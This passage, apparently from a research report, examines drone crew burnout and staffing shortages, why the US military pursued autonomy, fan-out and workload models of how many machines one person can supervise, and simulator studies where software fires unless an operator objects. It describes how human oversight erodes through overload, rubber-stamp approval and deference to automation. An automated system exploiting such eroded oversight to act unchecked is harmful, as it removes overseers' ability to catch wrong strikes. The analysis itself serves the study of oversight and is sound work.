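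Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Chappelle asked for the biggest sources of stress at work, and people named the things that wore them down every week. GAO asked how the job affected their physical and mental health, which invites people to talk about killing. GAO also counted the groups in which participants raised a subject, and those counts don't measure how many people it troubled or how badly. On the present evidence, long hours, shift work and understaffing explain most of the burnout, while killing is a separate source of harm that the stress surveys could easily understate.

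Congress ordered a study in the 2026 defence policy act that should provide better comparisons. The study must measure burnout, PTSD and moral injury in drone crews and image analysts, and compare them with aircrew who have flown in combat and people in "non-flying combat roles", according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025). The Pentagon must deliver it by the end of December 2026. Molly Campbell, a drone researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the study was unlikely to cover the short-range drone fighting seen in Ukraine, a kind of fighting in which the American military has little experience.

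### From shortage to exhaustion to departure

If missing colleagues are a main cause of burnout, a shortage can worsen as the remaining staff burn out and leave. For example, if ten people share 450 hours of work a week, each works 45 hours. If one leaves and nobody replaces them, the other nine work 50 hours each. If a second leaves, the remaining eight work about 56, which puts them in the group that was about twice as likely to report high distress.

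Strong evidence supports the first step, from shortage to overwork. Crews linked staff shortages to cancelled leave and extra shifts. Hardison and colleagues cited an Air Force comparison in which drone pilots flew more than 900 hours a year and fighter pilots about 250. An hour flying a drone from a desk is not equivalent to an hour in a fighter, but the drone pilots also had administrative work after their flights.

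Overwork exhausts drone crews by cutting into their sleep. Squadrons changed shifts every five to eight weeks, although health specialists at Creech Air Force Base told GAO that three or four months on the same shift would give the body time to adjust. On days off, people on night shifts could keep sleeping by day and miss time with their families, or stay up with them and return to work tired. Participants in 12 of GAO's 14 groups found it hard to get enough sleep. One participant recalled an internal survey in which people on long runs of night duty slept three or four hours, then flew combat missions for eight to twelve hours.

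Air Force rules require tired crew members to report lost rest and not fly, but health officials at one base said that crews often misreported how much they had slept. Members of one focus group agreed, saying they did not want the squadron to ground them because someone else would have to do their work. A shortage can therefore weaken a safety rule without anyone changing it, and can leave a tired person in charge of a weapon while official records list that person as rested.

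The evidence that exhaustion makes people leave is weaker. Hardison and colleagues reported that the Air Force expected unrest among crews to hurt retention and warned that this would worsen the shortage and increase the stress on those who stayed. The Washington Times (2020) reported that many overburdened operators had left for the Air National Guard or for private companies. The Guard is a natural choice if its crews are half as likely to be exhausted. But the pilot or sensor operator who told GAO of a plan to move there cited the lack of jobs for a spouse near Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. Contractors' salaries also attract people who are not burned out. None of these surveys followed the same people over time to see whether the exhausted ones were more likely to quit.

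The Air Force had filled its pilot posts by 2022, so the cycle can be broken. If exhaustion had been driving pilots out faster than the service could replace them, the shortage should have kept growing.

### Would automation give crews a rest?

Better software could address some of the complaints. Crews in the 2010 survey named inefficient computer procedures, badly designed workstations and the effort of following constant streams of sound and video. Ouma and colleagues recommended new technology to reduce the mental demands on crews, and expected it to lower the risk of burnout. Automation could also reduce the number of people on each shift. Suppose that 14 pilots cover two patrols, with one pilot at a time on each. If software let one pilot handle both, each would fly half as many hours. An all-night patrol would still need someone awake, but each pilot would work nights less often.

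If commanders used the spare pilots to fly two more patrols instead, each pilot would work the same hours as before and have two aircraft to watch. Norrholm told Army Times that the psychological risk would remain as long as people were involved in the fighting.

Other stressors, such as the difficulty of finding childcare at night, getting promoted or finding a job for a spouse, have little to do with flying, so automating it would not relieve them. Creech had no permanent housing, and GAO found that junior airmen who lived at the nearest large base drove about an hour each way. Sensor operators must also still watch the video when flight is automated. Those on the Global Hawk, which flies largely under automatic control, reported at least as much stress as those on the Predator and Reaper. Automating flight might even make the pilot's job more tiring in another way, since watching a screen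 on which little happens is hard work.

Hardison and colleagues ranked reducing workload first among their recommendations, followed by guaranteed time away from combat, better recruitment and retention, and better workstations and working conditions. Crews mostly asked for more colleagues and more predictable time off, which automation would provide only if the Air Force used the hours it saved for rest.

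## What planning documents give as the reason for autonomy

In their planning documents, the Air Force, the Navy and the Pentagon all openly gave personnel as a reason for autonomy, rather than citing only fast enemies and jammed radios. The Navy and the Pentagon listed personnel first. GAO's audits measured the shortage of drone crews and the surveys traced its effects, but neither explains why officials chose to automate. Planning documents are better evidence of motive because officials write them to win money and have to give reasons.

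### The 2009 projection

In 2009 the Air Force's Predators and Reapers flew 38 combat lines, up from five in 2004, and the service planned to reach 50 by 2011. Deptula (2009), the general in charge of the service's intelligence and surveillance, projected in *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* how many pilots those 50 lines would need under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Date in the briefing | Pilots for 50 lines | Saving as printed | Saving as calculated |
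|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per aircraft | 2011 | 570 | – | – |
| Several aircraft per pilot | 2012 | 250 | 56% | 56% |
| Several aircraft per pilot, and half the lines automated | None | 150 | 64% | 74% |

Under the existing system, 50 patrols took ten pilots each, or 500 pilots, and another 70 flew the seven aircraft that were always on their way to or from a patrol, for a total of 570. With one-to-many control, a single station would handle two patrols and one aircraft in transit. That would halve the pilots per patrol and remove the need for separate transit pilots, which would reduce the total to 250. Automating half the patrols as well would leave 25 patrols at five pilots each, or 125 pilots, plus 25 more to monitor the automated ones, for a total of 150. That is 420 fewer pilots than under the existing system, a saving of 74%. The printed figure of 64% is probably a slip, since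 no two of the three totals produce it.

If keeping one seat filled around the clock takes ten pilots, those 25 monitors would fill two or three seats, and each person on duty would watch about ten patrols. Even at 4.5 pilots per seat, which counts only the shifts to be covered, each would watch four or five. The same slide gives a maximum of four aircraft per pilot. The largest saving therefore depends on automated patrols needing much less attention than ordinary ones.

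To show that such savings were possible, the briefing compared drones with cranes in a container port. A conventional port has four operators per crane and an automated one has one operator per six cranes, a 24-fold gain. But cranes repeat a few movements in a closed yard, while a drone crew has to respond to whatever people on the ground do. The comparison fits the flight to and from the patrol area much better, and the Air Force planned to start there. *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), the full plan behind the briefing, projected that early changes would cut the operators needed for transit by up to 40%.

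The full plan implies that cutting pilots would reduce total staff by a much smaller percentage. In quiet conditions, one pilot and four sensor operators would control up to four aircraft. Four ordinary crews have eight people, so this arrangement would need three fewer people, a 38% cut, while reducing the number of pilots by 75%. The whole drone workforce would number nearly 15,000, including about 1,650 pilots, 5,500 maintainers and 5,300 people to process, analyse and distribute intelligence. Applying the briefing's 56% cut to all the pilots would reduce that workforce by about 6%.

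Even the halving of pilots, which the briefing projected for 2012, did not happen on time. By 2012 pilots had flown several aircraft at once for thousands of combat hours, but in November 2015 the Chief of Staff still set a minimum of ten pilots per line.

### Staffing for flight, speed for force

The plan's chapter on personnel acknowledges that the Air Force was about 100 pilots short for its larger drones, and that the fleet was growing too fast to keep filling posts with experienced pilots from crewed aircraft. Its planners expected the drone force to "overcome many of the current manpower challenges" as technology advanced, "especially with multi-aircraft control and autonomy". Multi-aircraft control is the Air Force's name for one-to-many control.

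The planners expected humans to have a less direct role in the decision to attack because computers would become so fast, not because pilots were scarce. By 2047, they thought, a machine could observe, orient itself, decide and act within microseconds or even nanoseconds. Humans would be "no longer 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The planners also expected enemies to automate their own drones.

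The planners would let machines make lethal decisions only if political and military leaders settled the legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for mistakes. They wanted a debate on these questions soon, so that the technology would not develop without guidance. People were to keep the power to override a machine or reduce its autonomy during a mission.

The last phase of the plan, from fiscal year 2025 to 2047, includes automatic target engagement, in which the aircraft itself attacks, along with swarms, hypersonic flight and automatic refuelling. The plan mentions staffing again here, as an expected result. A smaller number of operators would direct swarms instead of flying individual sorties, and personnel spending would move from operations and maintenance to design.

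This gives the claim about shortages some support, because the planners laid out a single sequence of steps from one pilot flying several aircraft to full autonomy. They justified the first step by efficiency and described it as keeping a "man in the loop", but justified the last by speed. A service could therefore fund the early steps because it was short of pilots and end up with most of the technology for automatic attack. However, the planners required a separate political decision before the last step, and they did not cite the shortage as a reason to take it.

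Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on drone capabilities, later made a similar distinction. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying that the service could not go on having people physically fly each drone. Baker wanted to take the man "out of the loop" and put him "on the loop", by which he meant one pilot in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous aircraft. He was talking about flying the aircraft, and a human would still decide on airstrikes, though "out of the loop" sounds like a proposal for autonomous weapons when quoted out of context.

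The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), which replaced the 2009 plan, set limits on one-to-many control that the earlier projection lacked. In the near term, a single crew could control several aircraft only if they used no lethal force and faced no serious opposition. The targets had to be immobile, and the mission could not involve watching the people or activity around them. Those conditions ruled out following a suspect for weeks, supporting troops under fire and carrying out strikes, which made up much of Reaper crews' work. The Air Force set these limits even though it was short of about a fifth of its drone pilots at the time, which gave it a reason to write looser rules.

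The 2014 planners thought machines would eventually be able to select and attack targets on their own. Like earlier planners, they wanted the Pentagon to address the legal, moral and ethical concerns first.

### Where staffing ranks

The Pentagon's roadmaps cover drones, ground robots and boats for all the services. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) lists reducing "the manpower burden" first among the reasons for more autonomy, followed by reducing reliance on constant high-speed communications links and speeding up decisions. The Department of the Navy's *Strategic Roadmap for Unmanned Systems* also puts fewer personnel first in its list of advantages, followed by less danger to sailors, lower operating costs and a faster decision cycle. *Widespread Integration* (Tuttle, 2018) dates the public summary of the Navy roadmap to May 2018.

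The *RPA Vector* gives its reasons in a different order. Its discussion of autonomy begins with tasks "on a scale beyond human capability" and combat decisions too fast for human reactions, and leaves efficiency to a later chapter. It also gives more weight to lost radio links, because the Air Force was turning from wars against insurgents to a possible war with a well-armed state in Asia. Insurgents could do little to jam a Predator, so planners in 2009 and 2011 could concentrate on who would fly it. The order of the reasons is weak evidence of their priority, though, and the Navy still put personnel first in 2018, when it was also concerned about China.

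The 2011 roadmap has the fullest official statement of the staffing argument. Flying 65 combat lines would take 1,750 pilots, while tight budgets were limiting the number of posts. The autonomy chapter defines the problem as the stress this demand for people put on the armed forces, and it quotes General Norton Schwartz, then Air Force Chief of Staff, as saying, "There is a place for automation here that reduces the manpower requirement." Schwartz meant both flying the aircraft and processing what they collected.

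The same chapter warns that autonomy can lead to "a loss of human attention to vital oversight" where the consequences may be lethal. Officials also thought autonomy might improve oversight, since an operator with less to do could "work the mission" instead of working the system. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) reports the same hope in the Pentagon's plan for 2017 to 2042, which would free people for tasks that need human decisions. The Pentagon had publicly stated the motive, the danger and the possible benefit by 2011, so its interest in autonomy can be explained without assuming a hidden pressure.

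### A shortage of people or the price of people

In these documents, "manpower" can mean either the supply of people or their cost. In 2009 the Air Force could not find enough pilots, but by 2014 the complaint was that people cost too much. Under the slogan "Take the 'man' out of unmanned", the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) called personnel the Pentagon's greatest single cost and called for fewer people to operate and maintain each system. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes a long-term Pentagon plan that similarly describes manpower as one of the department's "largest cost drivers".

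Defense Media Network's *The Dark Side of Unmanned Systems Autonomy*, by the retired naval aviator George Galdorisi, links autonomy to both staffing problems and personnel costs. General Philip Breedlove, then the Air Force's second-ranking officer, called crewing unmanned aircraft its "No. 1 manning problem". American spending on military personnel had risen from $74 billion in 2001 to $159 billion in 2012, although the number of people in uniform had fallen. Galdorisi described autonomy as a primary way to reduce both crews and lifetime costs.

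General Kwast's 2018 complaint about the number of people behind each drone was also mostly about money. According to *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs*, Kwast wanted more surveillance "for less people, for less money" and feared that a rival with cheaper forces would outspend the United States. He also worried about the drones' vulnerable satellite links. In 2026, cost was still prominent in the mission of the Pentagon's planned command for drones and robots, according to Vincent.

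The distinction between a shortage of operators and their cost matters because the Air Force must still pay operators after a shortage ends. Judging by the later documents, cost better explains why its interest in autonomy outlasted the pilot shortage, although the shortage may have helped start the work.

Officials also had an incentive to exaggerate the savings. From 2010 the Pentagon told programme managers to treat affordability as seriously as speed or power, so a promise to cut crews would have helped a project win funds. An official who mainly wanted a faster weapon could have made the same promise. The documents are therefore good evidence that staffing was an acceptable argument for autonomy, but weaker evidence that it decided what the services bought.

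The staffing argument comes closest to the choice of targets when it is applied to video analysis. The 2009 planners wanted research agencies to automate the labour-intensive parts of intelligence work, because the Air Force could not train analysts quickly enough. According to Galdorisi, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that one Predator could collect enough video in a day to occupy 19 analysts, who stared at "Death TV" for hours hoping to see something move. The officer called this "a waste of manpower". As a remedy, the *RPA Vector* proposes software that searches the data and can "nominate potential targets". People would still make the decision, but software would influence whom they considered attacking because of a shortage of analysts, regardless of the number of pilots.

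### The autonomy paradox

In *The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Blackhurst, Gresham and Stone disputed the promised savings, arguing that systems designed to reduce the need for human operators end up requiring more people to support them.

In their account, the problem changes as machines become more capable. A person who steers a robot by remote control can do nothing else. If the robot has more freedom, the person can turn to other work, but the robot often has more freedom than it can handle, and people trust it too much. Their example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They blame a tired crew's reluctance to override a computer that had identified the aircraft as a fighter, though they add that people still disagree over whether the crew or the computer was at fault. Operators of highly autonomous machines struggle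 to understand what the machines are doing and why.

Blackhurst and colleagues also cite a rule that the computer scientist Robin Murphy drew from studies of search and rescue. Under this rule, any robotic system will be less autonomous in use than its designers planned, and people will then lack good ways to coordinate with it, so someone has to fill that gap. Blackhurst and colleagues wanted engineers to design machines and human jobs together, and they expected savings to come from changing how a mission works, for example by finding a target with fewer aircraft.

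The evidence in the planning documents is weaker than their argument. Their main example is the drone that needs shifts of operators, maintainers and analysts, but the Predator had very little autonomy. The documents also state that human handlers controlled the vast majority of the nearly 20,000 robots and remotely operated vehicles sent to Iraq and Afghanistan. These cases show that remote control takes a lot of people. Finding out whether autonomy does too would require comparing the same mission before and after automation. Galdorisi's totals of about 168 people for a Predator, 180 for a Reaper and 300 for a Global Hawk do not provide that comparison, because the aircraft do different jobs.

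Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, makes a stronger argument because he draws on trials and combat with machines that do operate autonomously. In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, published in War on the Rocks, he describes travelling with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit in June 2022. Its drone was autonomous, but eight people had to drive into no-man's-land in a convoy, set up communications and hold their position for several hours. They included an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. Others had surveyed enemy jamming to plan the route, and image analysts had to study the pictures afterwards.

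Watling then considers giving a surveillance drone and a small tracked robot with a machine gun to an infantry squad of 12 soldiers in three teams of four. The robot cannot storm a trench, climb into a building or handle prisoners, so the two assault teams stay as they are. In the third team, the robot can fire more accurately than a human gunner. But it is bad at interpreting context, and Watling has watched such machines go on shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate. One soldier must therefore supervise it, and a second must stay with the first, since nobody should be alone on a battlefield. The drone operator also needs protection, because they see little beyond a screen or goggles. The squad therefore needs almost as many soldiers as before, although it is more lethal.

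Grouping the robots in a larger unit reduces staffing further. Watling accepts that two people could oversee all the firing of an anti-tank platoon, but the army would then need people to repair engines, electronics and software, and a crewed vehicle to tow robots out of soft ground. Some of these specialists could earn more in civilian jobs. He also points out that enemies respond, and once both sides have drones, each needs more people for air defence and electronic warfare.

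### Fewer operators per machine

Supporters of autonomy can reply that later systems need fewer people than the crude early ones. Pentagon officials wrote in their 2014 roadmap that "great strides" in autonomy and multi-platform control had already reduced the number of personnel, though they gave no figures and thought that much work remained. Watling concedes that automated analysis has lowered the number of people involved in a Reaper patrol, which could be as high as 150 by the 2010s. The number is still well above what aerial reconnaissance took before drones.

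Both sides may be right, because the reply is about people per machine and the paradox is about people in the whole force. The total is the number of patrols multiplied by the people each one needs, so a small reduction per patrol is soon cancelled out if commanders order more patrols. For example, 50 patrols with 150 people each need 7,500 people. Cutting five pilots from every patrol, as the 2009 briefing proposed, lowers the total to 7,250, but adding two patrols at the new staffing level raises it to 7,540.

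Demand for patrols did grow in that way for a decade, which supports the paradox. But the extra patrols have value, and a force that flies 52 patrols with the people it used to need for 50 has become more efficient, even if it saves no money. The evidence so far suggests that automation can reduce the number of operators per machine and has reduced some of the analysis, but that armies and air forces have tended to use the gain for more machines, more data and more maintenance.

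One-to-many control may still be worthwhile for an organisation short of one particular skill. It eases the shortage for an air force that lacks pilots but can recruit mechanics, whether or not its total staffing falls. That air force may later run short of software engineers instead.

Human oversight can weaken even as a force grows, because it depends on how many people watch each machine and decide what it may do. In Watling's anti-tank platoon, two people supervise every shot, yet the battalion around them is no smaller than before.

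## Models of how many machines one person can supervise

The largest saving in the Air Force's 2009 briefing depended on one pilot watching four or more aircraft. Whether a person can do that depends on how often each aircraft needs attention and for how long. Engineers have built models that use these two factors to calculate how many machines one person can supervise.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the estimated number of machines that one operator can handle effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring performance back to that level, including the time to work out what is wrong.

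Each machine goes through a repeating cycle of NT + IT seconds and occupies the operator for IT of them. It therefore uses up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is the number of such fractions that fit into the whole:

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 150 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention. In those 150 seconds the operator can deal with five other drones, so the fan-out is 150/30 + 1 = 6. A manually driven car has a neglect time of almost zero, so its fan-out is 1.

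The total of six drones includes the one the operator is attending to, which counts only if it keeps working during the interaction. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* contrasts a car, which moves while the driver steers, with a factory robot, which stands idle while someone sets it up. If the drones in the example had to stop for each interaction, only five would be working at any time.

Olsen and Wood also split interaction time into four parts: checking all the machines and choosing one, recalling what that machine was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. The first part grows with the number of machines, so a fan-out estimate from a trial with a single drone will be too high. In their experience, entering commands took little of the time, which limits what better controls can achieve.

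Neglect time was also hard to measure. The first measurements came from simulated robots running with nobody intervening, and they were much longer than the neglect times in actual use. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or when they did not trust it to get round an obstacle. So even a capable machine has a short neglect time if its operator distrusts it.

Researchers still use fan-out to choose fleet sizes. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for controlling drones, found that pilots took about 51 seconds to replan a route and 38 seconds to take manual control. Half of the interactions were take-offs, which took only about 5 seconds. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Together, these times imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12.

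### Time spent waiting

With six drones, the operator in the example is busy every second, and the arrangement works only if the drones need help strictly in turn. If two need it at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time can include the time a drone queues while the operator is busy with another one, and the time it goes unnoticed because the operator has lost situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. If the two delays add up to 20 seconds, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 150/50 + 1 = 4.

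To estimate the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest version showed a table of times. The most automated version used management by exception, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

The average wait in a queue was 35 seconds, but the average wait for an operator to notice a problem was 264 seconds. The researchers counted a delay as a failure to notice only when the operator was not doing anything else, so the longer delays occurred when operators were free to act. Including all the delays cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67% in the busier sessions. The 36% cut was for management by exception, so delays reduced capacity even when software carried out the attack.

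One version of the software was meant to save attention by highlighting busy periods ahead and suggesting changes to the schedule. Its users instead became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones that needed help. Each group had only three people, so this could be chance.

A simpler correction is to limit how busy the operator may be. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Each drone in the example takes a sixth of the operator's time. Four drones fill 67% of it and five fill 83%, so a 70% limit also gives a maximum of four drones.

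Queueing theory helps explain why the limit is so far below 100%. In the simplest textbook queue, requests arrive at random, and the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average handling time, where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. If interactions average 30 seconds, the average wait is 70 seconds when the operator is busy 70% of the time and 270 seconds at 90%. Waits are shorter with only a few drones, because a drone already waiting does not join the queue again, but they still rise steeply as the operator gets busier.

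*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots with laboratory and household-style tasks would be busy between 9% and 31% of the time on average, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive together or how long a robot can wait.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested four ways of predicting fan-out on 12 people who directed teams of two to eight simulated robots. The teams did best with four to six robots, and none of the methods predicted this consistently. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened neglect times, while people with eight left the robots alone for longer. As a result, the basic formula predicted a higher fan-out when the measurements came from trials with more robots.

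Adding waiting time made the predictions steadier but too low, even though Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula to give an upper limit. The formulas are more useful for comparing two designs than for deciding how many operators to employ.

### A model of the Predator pilot

The most detailed model of a military drone pilot came from the Air Force Institute of Technology. In *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, McGrogan and Schneider (2011) simulated the workload of a Predator pilot controlling one to four aircraft. Workload here means the mental demand of a task relative to a person's capacity.

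They started from an existing list of the pilot's tasks and used Army software to generate those tasks over a simulated shift, with messages arriving at random. Each task had scores for its demands on sight, hearing, thought, speech and movement. The software added up these scores, then added more when tasks competed, for example when two needed the pilot's eyes. In one simulated moment, three chat messages arrived while the pilot was following a moving target. The tasks scored 33.6 and the conflict between them 72.2, for a total workload of 105.8.

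Ten experienced Predator pilots from the Air National Guard checked the tasks and timings. They also helped to set a threshold for overload, since the workload scores have no natural unit. The pilots said that "dynamic" missions, such as following a vehicle or watching over a firefight, took all their attention. McGrogan and Schneider therefore simulated 12 hours of such a mission with one aircraft. Workload was below 58.3 90% of the time, and they rounded this to a saturation threshold of 60. The threshold is therefore set so that a pilot flying one aircraft on a dynamic mission exceeds it about a tenth of the time.

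| Aircraft per pilot | Time above 60, calm shift | Time above 60, shift with one dynamic event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

The dynamic event lasted about half an hour. A pilot with two aircraft was overloaded for a smaller share of the shift than a pilot with one aircraft on a continuous dynamic mission. With three aircraft, a single event was enough to push that share above the one-aircraft pilot's, and with four, it was twice the one-aircraft pilot's even on a calm shift.

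Giving each pilot a fourth aircraft also did little to reduce the number of pilots needed. In a separate staffing simulation, McGrogan and Schneider found that two aircraft per pilot reduced the number of pilots by 45%, three by 60% and four by 67%. Going from three to four added 7 percentage points to the reduction, while overload on a calm shift more than quadrupled. In the staffing simulation, they assumed that pilots could cope at every ratio, so the real reduction from the fourth aircraft could be even smaller.

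Those savings apply only to pilots, because each aircraft kept its own sensor operator and intelligence coordinator. Handing over an aircraft at the start and end of a shift took about 24 minutes, or 96 minutes for four. These handover briefings are undemanding, so the percentages in the table understate the workload of flying. In one four-aircraft mission, workload was above the threshold 36% of the time when the researchers excluded the briefings.

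Messages caused most of the extreme peaks. When McGrogan and Schneider removed all communication from a four-aircraft simulation, average workload fell by 23 points and the highest peak by 622. Automating the flying would reduce the clashes between steering and reading, but the pilot would still receive messages. Colombi, who supervised the thesis, concluded in *Modeling Pilot Workload for Multi-Aircraft Control of an Unmanned Aircraft System* (2011) that automation does not necessarily lower peak workload, because it works least well in emergencies and dynamic events. Colombi thought tools to assist the pilot were more promising than full automation.

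The researchers validated the model only for one aircraft, so its results for more aircraft are extrapolations. The simulated pilot starts every task the moment it arises, which exaggerates the peaks, because a real pilot would read three messages one after another or let the sensor operator steer for a while. But the model also treats time between tasks as free, when pilots use it to check on the aircraft and plan ahead, which takes longer with four aircraft than with one. Chance also affects the results. With four aircraft, the highest peak was 385 on the calm shift and only 351 on the shift with a dynamic event. The sharp rise after two or three aircraft is therefore more believable than any single percentage.

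### Seconds per decision

The same arithmetic applies to a person who approves decisions. In a hypothetical example, each machine sends the operator 6 decisions an hour, and the operator spends 70% of each hour, or 2,520 seconds, on them. Ten machines send 60 decisions an hour, which leaves 42 seconds for each, while fifty machines send 300, which leaves 8.4 seconds.

Suppose a proper check takes 42 seconds. With 50 machines, 300 decisions arrive each hour and the operator can check 60, so the backlog grows by 240 an hour. *Queue & AI* (2026) gives the general condition for avoiding this: the work must demand less human attention than the staff can supply. That demand includes reviewing the software's output and repairing the errors that reviewers miss, if those come back to the same team.

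There are three ways to get back to 42 seconds:

| | Operators | Decisions an hour that reach people | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 machines, nothing changed | 1 | 300 | 8.4 |
| More people | 5 | 300 | 42 |
| Fewer questions: 1.2 per machine an hour | 1 | 60 | 42 |
| Software settles four decisions in five | 1 | 60 | 42 |

An organisation that is short of operators will find the first way hard, since that way requires four more of them. It can reduce the number of questions by improving the machines, so that a drone steers round an obstacle instead of stopping for instructions. It can also run fewer machines or run them more slowly. The last way is to let software make choices that people used to make.

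The last two rows have identical numbers, so a manager who tracks only time per decision could not tell them apart. But only the last row involves handing decisions to software, possibly including whom to attack.

Leaving some decisions to software can be reasonable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. If the load exceeds that limit, the organisation must add reviewers, slow the work or pause the less important agents. Automated rules may handle low-risk, reversible actions, but people must still review irreversible or high-impact ones. Applied to drones, these rules would let software change a route but not approve a strike.

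An organisation can also do nothing and let approval become a formality, with operators spending 8.4 seconds on each request. This is the easiest response to a shortage because it takes no new rule or software, and it is probably the hardest to detect from outside.

### Where the assumptions fail

The fan-out formulas assume machines work independently. In a joint attack, one late drone can force the operator to replan the others, which lengthens interaction time. But a single command can also direct a whole group, which is the idea behind the swarms militaries have tested in the field. Interaction time then applies to the group as a whole, so dividing it by the number of drones means little.

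The time-per-decision calculation also assumes that decisions arrive at a steady rate, but bad weather or jamming can affect every machine in an area at once. If all 300 decisions for an hour arrived within ten minutes, an operator who did nothing else would have two seconds for each.

Treating all tasks as equal can make the operator's position look worse than it is. Suppose ten machines raise 60 decisions in an hour, and the operator has an average of 42 seconds for each. If 57 are route changes that take 10 seconds each and three are possible strikes, the route changes use 570 seconds, which leaves almost 11 minutes for each strike. An average of 42 seconds can therefore allow careful decisions about force, if the operator can tell which requests matter and the serious ones do not all arrive together.

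These models' most serious weakness for judging human oversight is that they measure how much work gets done and ignore whether the operator's judgement is sound. If the operator in the first example stopped checking properly and cut each interaction from 30 seconds to 3, fan-out would rise from 6 to 51. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a similar flaw in neglect time, which a designer can lengthen just by making a robot slower, so they wanted designers to also measure how well the task was done.

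People who build AI agents face the same temptation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput and treat human oversight as separate from the quality of the system. Reviewers also tire. In the simulations for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending more of an agent's actions to a human could produce a worse outcome because of this fatigue. The result comes from a model, not from tests on people, but it suggests that 42 seconds of a reviewer's attention may be worth less in the eighth hour than in the first.

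In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo argue against simply maximising fan-out, the number of robots per person. In their harder simulated task, one operator or a pair directed 14 robots searching for bombs and mines. Pairs found about 30 mines and single operators 28, but people in pairs reported 36% less mental activity, and each answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. The second operator was largely wasted if judged by fan-out, but an operator needs such spare attention when a routine patrol suddenly requires a decision about force.

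## Simulator experiments on supervising several vehicles

Fan-out formulas predict how much work one operator can handle, but experiments with people are needed to find out whether that operator still notices a wrong target. In a simulator, researchers can cancel a target mid-mission or make an engine fail, then count how many of these events the operator misses.

### Drones that fire unless someone objects

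*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports the full results of an MIT experiment comparing drones that wait for an order to fire with drones that fire unless someone stops them. The experiment also supplied the waiting times for the fan-out formula. These include the 264 seconds lost to unnoticed problems, which is the average total for a half-hour mission, not the length of a single wait. The 12 participants were mostly students, and nine had some military experience. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour missions with 19 targets each. The plan changed seven times in the quiet mission and 13 times in the busy one, because new threats appeared, drones broke down or headquarters changed its orders. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real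 strike.

Three people used each version of the software:

| Version | What the software did | Who armed and fired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed times and next actions in a table | Operator | Middling score, most wrong strikes |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline | Operator | Middling score, fewer wrong strikes |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested changes | Operator | Lowest score in the busy mission, fewer wrong strikes |
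| Management by exception | Showed the timeline and carried out the attacks | Software, unless the operator objected within 30 seconds | Highest score, more wrong strikes than passive or active |

The drones also spent the least time waiting for attention under management by exception. Its users had the best grasp of what was happening at any moment, probably because they had fewer actions to perform and more time to watch the map, but they were no better than the others at predicting what would come next. In the busy mission they scored significantly higher than the active group, but not significantly higher than the other two groups.

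The wrong strikes hit targets that headquarters had taken off the list during the mission. The researchers' summary describes these targets as friendly. A red message and a sound announced each cancellation, and there were about two cancellations in the quiet mission and three in the busy one. People using management by exception destroyed more of these targets than people using the passive or active version, and people who did everything by hand destroyed the most.

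There were only eight wrong strikes, an average of two per version. A test for differences between the versions gave p = 0.878, so chance alone would produce a spread at least this large almost nine times in ten. This is therefore only weak evidence that management by exception leads to more wrong strikes, and it did not lead to more than manual control. The evidence for an effect of pace is stronger, since seven of the eight strikes happened in busy missions (p = 0.034).

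Mitchell and colleagues think operators made the mistake for different reasons. Those with manual control were always busy and coped by checking the screens in a fixed routine, so they may have fired out of habit. Those using management by exception had time to intervene but left the arming and firing to the computer. They readily changed the drones' routes, which they saw as their own job, but were reluctant to interfere with firing, which they saw as the computer's.

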